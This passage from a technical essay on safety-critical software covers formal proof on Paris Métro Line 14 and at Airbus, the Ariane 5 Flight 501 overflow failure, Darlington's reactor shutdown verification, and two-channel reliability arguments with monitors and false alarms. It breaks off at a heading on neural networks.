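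Refinement continues until the program uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, describes this last form, B0, as B without sets and quantification ("for all" and "there exists"). A translator turns B0 into the final code, which was Ada on Line 14.

The finished program still contains runtime checks. Code that calls enter must satisfy its precondition, and the natural way to do that is to check busy(s) first. The proof shows that no path through the program skips this check.

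### The obligations a machine could not prove

According to Pelhate, the safety-critical core of Line 14 consisted of 1,150 components and 115,000 lines of B, which produced 27,800 proof obligations and 86,000 lines of Ada. The developers proved all the obligations. Bonvoisin, also of RATP, later put the Ada at 150,000 lines.

Much, but not all, of this work is automatic. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical onboard controller of the same kind, with 23,000 obligations. The prover handled 83% of them without help, which left about 3,900 for engineers to prove by guiding the tool step by step. The engineers made this easier by adding 3,000 mathematical rules to the prover. The tools could confirm 85% of these rules automatically. For the other 450 or so, somebody wrote a proof in ordinary language and a third party checked it. A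 false rule could let the prover accept a false obligation, so this largely mechanical proof still depends on several hundred arguments that only people have checked.

Use of the method has since grown well beyond Line 14. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a later controller with 300,000 lines of Ada and 160,000 proof obligations. About 100 metro lines use an Alstom product whose code comes from B.

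### A processor that checks its own arithmetic

All those proofs assume that the computer executes the program correctly. A failing chip or a stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and the program will then compute with a value that its code did not produce. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the developers of Line 14 dealt with this by combining B with the Vital Coded Processor. SACEM had already used a coded processor.

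A coded processor stores every number in a redundant form and checks that form as it runs. Suppose it multiplies each number by 97 and adds the variable's signature. A braking distance of 5 with signature 11 becomes 97 × 5 + 11 = 496, and a margin of 7 with signature 23 becomes 702. Their sum is 1,198, which leaves a remainder of 34 when divided by 97. This remainder is the sum of the two signatures whatever the values of the variables, so the engineers can calculate it before the train runs.

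A single flipped bit changes a stored number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the remainder comes out wrong. If the processor adds the braking distance to itself by mistake, the remainder is 22. Adding a cycle number in the same way exposes a value left over from an earlier cycle. About one random corruption in 97 would still leave the right remainder, but with a 40-bit constant in place of 97 this falls to about one in a trillion. When the remainder is wrong, the equipment withholds its output and the train brakes. This is runtime enforcement, and it works on a railway because a stopped train is usually safe.

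The B proof therefore didn't need to cover hardware failures. If the engineers derive the expected remainders from the source code without using the compiler, the same check also catches many compiler errors. But a wrong braking formula, if executed correctly, still produces the expected remainders, so only the proof could rule out that fault.

Lecomte and colleagues say that B cannot make software SIL 4 by itself, because the hardware can also fail. They describe a newer design in which two small processors each run two versions of the program, compiled from the same B model by different tools. The system compares all four results, and a processor reboots if its results diverge. Because the versions share a model, they would also share any mistake in it, as Knight and Leveson's student programs often shared mistakes. The comparison is meant to catch faults in the hardware and the compilers,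 and the developers rely on proof to catch mistakes in the model.

Some things fell outside both methods. Pelhate says B did not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software underneath the application. The program also needs a map of the track, and if the map shows a downhill stretch as level, a proved braking calculation gives too short a distance. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) says the Line 14 developers kept the map inside the B project. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) reports that when Siemens installed a proved product on the San Juan metro, engineers had to validate its assumptions about the network separately. Checking 100,000 items of track data against 1,000 rules by hand usually took more than six months, but a tool does it in minutes once someone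 has written the rules in B's notation.

### What Line 14 still tested

Pelhate compares the usual life cycle with the one that uses B, in which proof replaces unit tests. Integration tests between the B software and everything else remain, as do validation tests of the whole product. A later airport shuttle at Roissy followed the same process, which Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) summarises as "no Unit Tests". So the claim in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* is right about unit tests of the safety-critical software, but it would be wrong about testing in general.

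The tests that were still run are part of the evidence for the proof. Lecomte and colleagues report that after the proof was complete, nobody detected a bug during functional validation, integration or on-site testing, or in service up to the time they wrote. Their employer, CLEARSY, sells Atelier B. In June 2024 it made a similar claim in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, which credits the software with more than 25 years of reliability and says that it "continues to guarantee" safety. But according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, RATP's replacement for the old automation had carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024. The new system may have inherited some of the proved models, since Leuschel says Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for many other lines. Even so, the 1998 software's record ends at about 25 years, and the new system has been in service only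 since 2024.

The record is impressive, but statistically it can't support a SIL 4 claim. If 19 trains run 20 hours a day for 25 years, they accumulate about 3.5 million hours. With no failures in that time, the calculation used for airliners gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 1.2 million hours, which falls short of SIL 4 by a factor of more than 80. Siemens has now equipped 72 trains, but even that many running for the same period would fall short by a factor of more than 20. Confidence in the software at that level has to come mostly from the proofs and the coded processor.

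### One C function at a time

Airbus introduced proof on a smaller scale. Its engineers prove that individual C functions meet their detailed requirements, a technique they call unit proof. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus has used it since 2002. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006) report in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that it replaces unit testing for a critical application on the A380. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report the same in *Testing or Formal Verification* for parts of the critical software on the A350 and the A400M military transport.

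Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *Formalise to automate*, work through a real function that reports on a memory transfer. Its contract requires it to read a 32-bit status register exactly once. It must return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, and "OK" if both are clear. The register can hold 4.3 billion values, but three tests are enough for full MC/DC coverage. The proof tool works backwards through the code from the required result to find what must be true at the start, and a prover then shows that it is true for every value of the register. The tool also checks that the contract specifies a result for every input. The whole proof was automatic for this function.

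At Airbus, the savings are limited to tests of individual functions. The tool proves each function using stand-ins for the functions it calls, so unit proof misses a programmer's wrong idea of what a called function does, as Souyris and colleagues point out. In B, the proof obligations also cover calls between components, which helps explain why Lecomte and colleagues write that integration testing "almost completely disappears" along with unit testing. Airbus engineers still test the integrated software on its hardware, including its timing.

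Souyris and colleagues expect tests on real hardware to remain compulsory. They also want these tests because a new aircraft usually gets new flight-control computers along with its new software, and the software tests help to find defects in the computers.

### What the certifiers credited

The certification authorities accepted unit proof in place of unit tests. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus had to agree this with the authorities as an alternative method of compliance, because it departed from DO-178B, the guidance in force before DO-178C and DO-333.

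To get the credit, Airbus also had to show that its contracts covered all the behaviour of the code, and it had to analyse the compiled code. It had to qualify Caveat, its original proof tool, by running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected answers. The certifiers therefore accepted proofs partly because the prover had been tested. By 2018 Airbus was replacing Caveat with a newer tool, Frama-C, and introducing CompCert, a compiler formally proved to preserve the meaning of the source program.

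Brahmi and colleagues describe a process in which engineers choose whether to prove or test each function. They can prove about 90% of the implementation, and about 90% of those proofs are automatic. Engineers still unit-test assembly code and awkward C. Proof and testing both start from the same contract. One tool translates it into either a formula for the prover or a test that evaluates the formula after the function runs.

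These figures come from Airbus's own engineers, who measured success mainly by cost. Verification had reached about 70% of the cost of developing the software. The engineers aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. They had not managed this by 2018, but expected a 50% cut on their first two projects. The figures don't show whether proved functions have fewer faults in service than tested ones, which would be more useful to a certifier.

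### No division by zero

Airbus also uses proof to look for runtime errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. Engineers don't have to write a contract to rule these out, because they are errors in any program. Airbus uses Astrée, a static analyser that computes a range for each variable guaranteed to contain every value it can take.

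The ranges are deliberately too wide, so that the analyser never misses a real error, but this can cause false alarms. Suppose x lies between −100 and 100 and the program divides by x² + 1. A crude analyser that treats x² as the product of two unrelated numbers computes its range as −10,000 to 10,000 and warns of a possible division by zero, although x² + 1 is never less than 1. An analyser with a rule that squares aren't negative gives no warning. To make Astrée usable, its developers had to tailor it to the kind of control program that Airbus writes, until it gave almost no false alarms.

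In November 2003, Astrée automatically proved that the A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, contained no runtime errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a PC, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. From January 2004, its developers extended Astrée to analyze the A380's flight control software, which had about a million lines according to Cousot (2007). Airbus began using Astrée in operation at the end of that year.

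Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, say that Airbus does not treat proof of the absence of runtime errors as an alternative to testing. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* could wrongly suggest that Airbus dropped the tests, because it presents this analysis as covering every possible execution, "not a selection of test cases". In 2018 Airbus was still running Astrée before certification, while it claimed certification credit for other static analyses, which bound a program's memory use and running time or check its data flow.

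Frama-C's unit proofs assume that arithmetic does not overflow and that certain pointers never refer to the same memory, and Astrée also checks both assumptions. Another analyser, Fluctuat, shows that rounding errors are small enough for a proof to treat the computer's numbers as exact. These results all depend on the input ranges that engineers specify, and they no longer apply if a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range in flight.

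## Ariane 5: a runtime check with no safe response

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because a number went outside the range its software could store. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched it from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 with four Cluster scientific satellites on board. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, it swerved, broke up and exploded. According to Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the loss cost 1.9 billion francs (about $370 million) and delayed the programme by a year. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reported the findings of the inquiry board that ESA and the French space agency had appointed.

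### How the rocket lost its bearings

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. Each used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's attitude and movement. The main computer steered using the active unit's data and would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

Each unit also ran an alignment function, which finds the vertical and true north while the rocket stands on the pad. The function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results mean nothing after lift-off. One of these results, the horizontal bias (BH), indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

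About 30 seconds after lift-off, BH became too large to convert. The standby unit's computer detected this and raised an exception, a signal that interrupts a program when an operation fails. The programmers had not protected this conversion, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions: it reported a failure, stored the details in memory and shut down its processor. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

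The main computer now had no working unit to switch to, and it processed the active unit's last output, a diagnostic bit pattern, as flight data. It swung the nozzles of the boosters and main engine as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces began to break it up 39 seconds after ignition. The boosters tore away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

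The cause is unusually certain for an accident of this kind. Search teams recovered both inertial units near the launch pad, and the data in the units' memory matched this account. The units' software also failed in the same way when engineers ran it in a simulation of the actual flight.

### Shutting down a healthy unit

The check correctly detected that the number did not fit, but the shutdown it triggered in the units destroyed the rocket. The board described the two units as "still healthy".

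Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware failure, because two units rarely break on the same flight, so the main computer can almost always use the other one. But a design fault can stop both units. Even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. The Ariane units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so an input that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other.

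The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Engineers assumed software was correct until someone showed it was at fault. The board preferred to treat software as faulty until the best accepted methods could demonstrate that it was correct.

On Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a failed check stops the train, but a rocket 30 seconds into flight can't safely stop. The units couldn't restart either, because recalculating the rocket's attitude after a shutdown is too difficult in flight. Any safe response had to keep sending usable attitude data to the main computer.

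The software could have responded safely by replacing any BH above 32,767 with 32,767 and continuing. Since the alignment results served no purpose after lift-off, the wrong value would probably have done no harm. The flight would probably also have survived if the computer had not detected the overflow and had stored a meaningless number.

Le Lann points to two unwritten assumptions, that a failed unit goes silent and that at most one unit fails. He argues that the main computer should have handled error messages separately from flight data. That would have prevented a dangerous confusion between the two, but both units would still have been lost. Adding more identical units would not have helped either. If up to f units can send wrong values, a system needs at least 2f + 1 units to outvote them, so tolerating one bad unit takes three. Three identical units would all have stopped at the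 same point in this flight.

Half of the induction for the vehicle approaching a wall showed that braking is a safe response, because the vehicle still has room to brake whenever the check fails. The Ariane engineers needed a similar argument that the main computer still receives attitude data it can steer by whenever an exception occurs. Engineers who build trusted backup controllers for aircraft must make the same kind of argument about the backup.

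De Dalmau and Gigou describe the repairs in *Ariane-5*. Engineers switched off alignment after lift-off and changed exception handling so that an exception no longer shuts down the processor in flight. If a processor stops anyway, the unit now holds its outputs at their last valid values. But if the rocket is turning at one degree per second, a frozen attitude reading is wrong by five degrees after five seconds. At the time of the article, engineers had tested the changes on the units' software but had not yet validated them in a simulation of the whole system.

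The next flights, 502 and 503, could not show whether the new response to the overflow was safe. Both flew with alignment switched off after lift-off, as Le Lann points out in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, so the overflow could not recur.

### An argument made for another rocket

Engineers had known that conversions like this one could overflow. The inertial unit came from Ariane 4 with practically the same software, and its designers had limited its computer's load to 80%. Since protecting a conversion takes processor time, they analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each of these three was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

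Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, say that this analysis was right for Ariane 4's trajectory. Its conclusion was right, because BH stayed within the limit there with an adequate margin. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. The source code also included no reason for leaving BH unprotected, which made the assumption hard for an outside reviewer to find.

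Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, BH had stayed small enough because the rocket was still moving slowly sideways when the alignment function stopped. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) treats the loss as a case where an assumption about the physical environment, made in Ariane 4's design, was false for Ariane 5.

The 40 seconds of extra running time also came from Ariane 4. If controllers halted an Ariane 4 countdown in its last few seconds, a new alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they could miss a short launch window. Keeping the function running for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode avoided this delay, and controllers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed they did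 this because they were reluctant to change a program that worked.

The fault could easily have gone undetected during the flight. By the board's timings, the alignment function would have stopped on its own about ten seconds after the overflow. Andre Van Gaver, head of ESA's Ariane 5 programme office, told FlightGlobal that with another eight seconds the flight would probably have succeeded and "we would have been none the wiser".

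A formal proof could have had the same weakness as the engineers' reasoning. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's range of velocities would have correctly shown that BH always fits, but the result would not have applied to Ariane 5. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) likewise states that verification could have found the problem only if the specification included the new range of values. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

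A proof would still have had the advantage of requiring explicit numerical limits, whereas a person can accept "a large margin of safety" without seeing a number. An analyser such as Astrée would have kept warning about the conversion until somebody entered limits that ruled out an overflow. Ariane 5's engineers could then have compared those limits with the new rocket's trajectory.

One realistic release test would also have exposed the fault. The failure would have occurred on an ordinary Ariane 5 flight, unlike the once-in-a-billion-hours failures that testing is poor at finding. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the planned trajectory. They had intended to include the real units' electronics and software in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They gave technical reasons,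 such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals, and also said that the units should count as fully qualified already. The board accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5.

The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about values from the equipment, and check it against the limits on the equipment's use. It also wanted the documents that justify design decisions to receive as much attention as the code. ESA and its partners accepted all the recommendations, according to ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996). Omitting a check can be reasonable when processor time is short, but someone then has to re-examine the justification whenever the system or its environment changes.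 The same applies when developers use a proof to justify removing checks from shipped code.

### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer called the loss a "reuse specification error". Their remedy was Design by Contract, a method in which programmers give every routine its own preconditions and postconditions. Eiffel, the programming language that Meyer designed, has built-in support for these contracts. For the BH conversion they proposed this precondition:

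horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

They thought such contracts would "probably" have prevented the loss. Testers could have switched on the assertions and seen one fail. More importantly, reviewers would have checked that every call satisfied its precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 did not meet a condition written for Ariane 4.

Garlington (1997), a developer of flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disputed this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. Garlington first objected to the proposed precondition, which takes an integer as its input. The software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have occurred before the program evaluated the condition. The condition also has no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which does not fit in 16 bits either.

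The right value for Maximum_bias depends on a scale factor, because the line of Ada code in Miné's (2012) lecture slides, *Introduction*, multiplies BH by that factor before converting it. In Garlington's sample program, which uses invented numbers, a bias of 25 becomes 32,767 and Ariane 4's maximum of 20 becomes 26,214. A precondition that set the limit on the unscaled bias at 32,767 would therefore accept values far too large to convert safely.

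These mistakes are easy to correct. Garlington's stronger objection is that reviewers lacked the information to judge whether BH could exceed its limit. They needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. Reviewers at the unit's supplier might also have lacked the expertise, since another company was responsible for the complete rocket. Assertions would not have helped in the tests that engineers ran, because none put the real unit through an Ariane 5 flight.

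The people who reused the component may never have looked at its code, so they could easily have missed a contract written there. In a newsgroup exchange (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), Gillon objected that the Ariane engineers had reused a complete inertial unit, not a software module. De Dalmau and Gigou's account supports him, since it describes a programme that treated each piece of equipment as a single item and did not study its embedded software in the same detail.

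Jézéquel later made a narrower claim, on a web page that also carries criticism from the Ada advocate Robert Dewar. He wrote that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that engineers must check a component's specification before they reuse it. The board's findings support this claim. The board said that the unit's specification should have stated the operating limits that resulted from its design, and that this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a statement would have been a contract for the whole unit, in a document that the rocket's engineers had reason to read, and it would not have required Eiffel.

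Peter Ladkin reached a similar conclusion in an article for the University of Bielefeld (1998). He classed the loss as a requirements error and found Jézéquel and Meyer's reasoning defective, but he agreed that programmers should state their assumptions about data ranges. He suggested the programming language should make them write "no handler" wherever they leave an exception unhandled, so that safety examiners would see it.

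Garlington is more convincing about what would have caught this fault, because simulations after the accident showed that a test with the real software and trajectory would have exposed it. Jézéquel and Meyer are right that the limit on BH should have stayed with the unit when it was reused on a new rocket, but they go too far in saying that a contract in the code would "probably" have caught the fault, since reviewers lacked the trajectory.

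They also considered leaving assertions switched on in flight, though they expected the limit on processor load to rule this out. Leaving them on would have made no difference on flight 501, because a failed assertion raises an exception, and the units' specification required the processor to shut down after any exception.

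## Reactor shutdown: two channels, one simple enough to prove

A nuclear reactor can respond safely to a failed check by shutting down, an option the Ariane rocket lacked. At the Darlington station east of Toronto, each of the four reactors has two separate shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons. In each system, three identical trip computers compare measurements such as neutron flux and coolant flow with their limits. The reactor shuts down, or trips, if two of the three signal a shutdown. A different computer controls the reactor in normal operation, so the trip computers only have to do runtime enforcement.

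These were the first shutdown systems in Canada to leave the decision to software. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never judged such software and withheld the station's licence until engineers had checked the code mathematically.

### The regulator's doubts

In 1982 the Board told the utility, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to computerised shutdown. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes how the Board lost confidence. In 1985 it complained that programmers had started coding before the specification was released. In 1987 its staff found discrepancies in the documents and hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who concluded that reviewers could not tell from the documentation whether the software was adequate. He recommended restructuring the program. Ontario Hydro refused,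 because the code had a good history and a rewrite might introduce new faults.

In 1989 the two sides agreed to check the existing code against tables of required behaviour. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how three groups divided the work. The first wrote the tables of required behaviour. The second studied the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs in terms of its inputs. The third compared the two sets of tables.

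Suppose the reactor must trip when a reading is 100 or more. The code calculates margin = 100 − reading and trips when the margin is below zero. The second group eliminates the intermediate variable, so its table shows a trip when the reading is above 100. The two tables differ only at exactly 100, where the code fails to trip. The analysts then have to decide whether the difference matters.

The teams did this by hand, using a spreadsheet to lay out the tables, so the result was not a machine-checkable formal proof. The system that drops the rods had only about 2,500 lines of executable code, but the specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

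The participants disagree about what the exercise found. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Staff at Ontario Hydro and at AECL, which developed the shutdown systems, said that nobody had found a safety-related problem and that they needed the tables only to get the licence. Both sides were defending earlier positions, but Craigen and colleagues also report that the developers changed the code in a few places where a discrepancy affected safety. This is the best evidence that the check was useful, since the utility had good reason to avoid changes so late.

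Ontario Hydro had expected software to save it C$1 million. According to the survey, the check took 35 person-years and used a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. The delay cost far more, because the licence came at least two or three months late and each month added C$20 million in interest.

Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility who worked on the check, gives a harsher account in *Parnas Tables*. Kelly puts the cost of the verification at more than C$18 million and sees "no increase in safety" from it. That figure appears to be based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which is much more labour than the survey counted. Kelly also objects that the check ignored the compiler, the operating-system kernel and the program's timing. Ladkin lists gaps of this kind, and here they were left to testing.

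In February 1990 the Board licensed full-power operation, but it told Ontario Hydro that the software was acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term" and asked for a redesign. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the Board thought it would be hard to judge the safety of any later change without repeating the whole check.

### Tables first, then code

For the redesign in the 1990s, the engineers wrote the tables before the code. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, give a real example, for two buttons that switch a special limit on neutron power on and off:

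| ON button | OFF button | Special limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

Nuclear engineers can read such a table without training in logic, and a theorem prover can check it. *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification* (Lawford, Froebel and Moum, 2001) describes how the prover, PVS, generates two proof obligations for each table. No two rows may apply at once, and at least one row must apply to every possible input. If the engineers had forgotten the last row here, the second obligation would be false, and the failed proof would help them find the missing case.

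The engineers also used PVS to show that the software design matched the requirements. PVS handled about 70% of the design's more than 200 blocks, according to *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012). Engineers argued the rest by hand, including timing. They also repeated all of the tools' work by hand, because a regulator gives little credit for a tool whose mistakes could go unnoticed. The tools were still valuable because they could rerun all the block proofs overnight after any change, which addressed the Board's concern about maintenance.

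Lawford and Wassyng insist that formal verification should not reduce testing, because proofs are about models, whereas tests run the real system. The regulator audited only samples of the work, and the developers could not predict which ones.

*The Future of Safety for SaMD* treats the two projects as one when it says that a theorem prover confirmed the Darlington design and that the case is among the earliest in which a national regulator accepted proof. The Board granted the 1990 licence based on tables compared by hand, and the theorem prover came later.

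### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Darlington's two shutdown systems are similarly complex, but those at Britain's Sizewell B reactor are less evenly matched. Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, which are events that call for a shutdown. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

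Littlewood, who worked on the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s, later analysed pairs of channels like this with Rushby in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Channel A is complex and fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability pA. Channel B is simple and possibly perfect, where "perfect" means that it will not fail dangerously on any demand. The probability that B is not perfect is pB, which is one minus its probability of fault-freeness, the measure used for airliners.

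The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB

The first step is an inequality because an imperfect B might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume instead that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

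The remaining step is to simplify the probability that A fails, given that B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect does not depend on which demand arises. If we already know pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives us no information about whether today's demand is one that defeats A. The probability is therefore just pA, and

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

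This argument doesn't work for two failure rates. Suppose we know instead that B fails on 1% of demands. As with separately written programs, demands that are hard for A are often hard for B too. In the worst case, B fails on every demand that A fails on, so the system still fails on one demand in a thousand, no better than A alone. The system's exact failure rate is the product of the two channels' rates plus the covariance of their difficulty functions. Engineers rarely know this covariance, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both channels.

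To see why the theorem avoids this problem, suppose a hundred reactors have identical A channels and separately developed B channels. Ninety-nine of the B channels are perfect, and the other fails whenever A does. The reactor with the imperfect B fails on one demand in a thousand and the others never fail, so the average probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁵. Hard demands can't raise this average, because the calculation already assumes that the imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

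In this example, 10⁻⁵ is the probability of failure on a demand that an assessor should assign to any one reactor without knowing which kind of B it has. None of the hundred reactors actually fails at a rate of one demand in 100,000.

Splitting the claim between the two channels greatly reduces the number of tests needed. At 95% confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 demands without a failure, but a claim of 10⁻³ for channel A takes only about 3,000. The rest of the claim comes from being 99% sure of B, for which a formal proof is good evidence.

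pB must cover faults in the specification as well as errors in B's proof, so Littlewood and Rushby do not define it as the probability that the proof is wrong. A single failure in testing refutes the claim that B is perfect, and the developers must then replace the whole channel.

### When the assessor doubts both numbers

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly. An assessor has a range of beliefs about each, so the bound becomes the average of pA × pB over those beliefs. This equals the product of the two averages only if the beliefs are independent. They may not be, because an assessor who sees A fail in a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which is a reason to doubt B as well.

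Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the safety analysis behind both channels is poor. If it is poor, pA is 0.05 and pB is 0.5. If it is sound, they are 0.0005 and 0.005. The averages are still about 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.005 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

This is 25 times the simple product, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the analysis is poor.

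Littlewood and Rushby argue that such dependence can come only from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. Their correction sets aside a probability C that a common fault exists, and assumes that with such a fault both channels fail on every demand. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB when there is no common fault. With C = 10⁻⁵ and the earlier figures, this gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They borrow the value of C from British nuclear practice, which recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

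Taken literally, C = 10⁻⁵ requires 99.999% confidence that the channels share no fault, which is hard to justify when both depend on the same safety analysis. The assessor with a 1% doubt about that analysis would have to set C to 0.01, raising the bound to 1%. That bound is much too pessimistic, because a shared mistake rarely makes both channels fail on every demand. A mistake that has a 1% chance of existing and would affect one demand in a thousand adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability that both channels fail on a demand. An assessor could defend a small C this way, but would have to estimate the effects of a mistake that nobody has found.

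C also limits the gain from better channels. Littlewood and Rushby think that tests could support a pA of 10⁻⁴ and that proof could support a similar pB, although they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing pB. The product would then be 10⁻⁸, but with C at 10⁻⁵ the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

In *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) found a way to do without C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 15%, regardless of how the two doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". But the method puts no limit on how unreliable the system may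 be if either claim is wrong, so it doesn't give an average failure probability.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the demand for perfection by allowing B to be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it may have faults if they cause failures extremely rarely. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of similar earlier systems as further evidence of perfection.

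### False alarms

A second channel that can shut down the reactor can also shut it down unnecessarily. At Darlington an unnecessary shutdown is safe but expensive, because coal or gas stations have to replace the lost power, whereas a false alarm in an aircraft can be dangerous.

Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, such as a computer that manages an aircraft's fuel. If the operating system (the system being monitored) does something dangerous FA times per hour, the rate of dangerous events that the monitor misses is at most

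M₁ + FA × PB₁

PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching danger. M₁ is the rate of missed events due to anything the monitor shares with the operating system, such as a sensor. The rate of false alarms is at most

M₂ + F × PB₂

Here F is the false-alarm rate of a monitor that is imperfect in this respect, PB₂ is the probability that it is imperfect, and M₂ again covers shared parts.

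A false alarm requires only the monitor to go wrong, while a missed event requires the operating system to do so as well. Suppose the operating system does something dangerous once in 100,000 hours and PB₁ is 10⁻³. Ignoring shared parts, the monitor misses at most one dangerous event in 100 million hours. If an imperfect monitor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours and PB₂ is also 10⁻³, false alarms may occur once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as missed events. If the two are equally harmful, false alarms account for almost all the remaining risk.

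In May 1997, the main instrument displays on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had detected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second and automatically reset the data bus. The designers had assumed that such a reading must be bad data from a faulty bus, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. As on Ariane 5, a check shut off working equipment because its designers had misjudged what an extreme value meant.

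The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded. A condition such as "roll rate above 40 degrees per second" identifies a faulty bus better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the condition's accuracy as a matter of reliability, which the monitor's probability of perfection does not cover.

Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps produced the right commands but could not send them over the data bus. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms.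 The crew landed at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, since this would reveal the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

### A neural network as the complex channel

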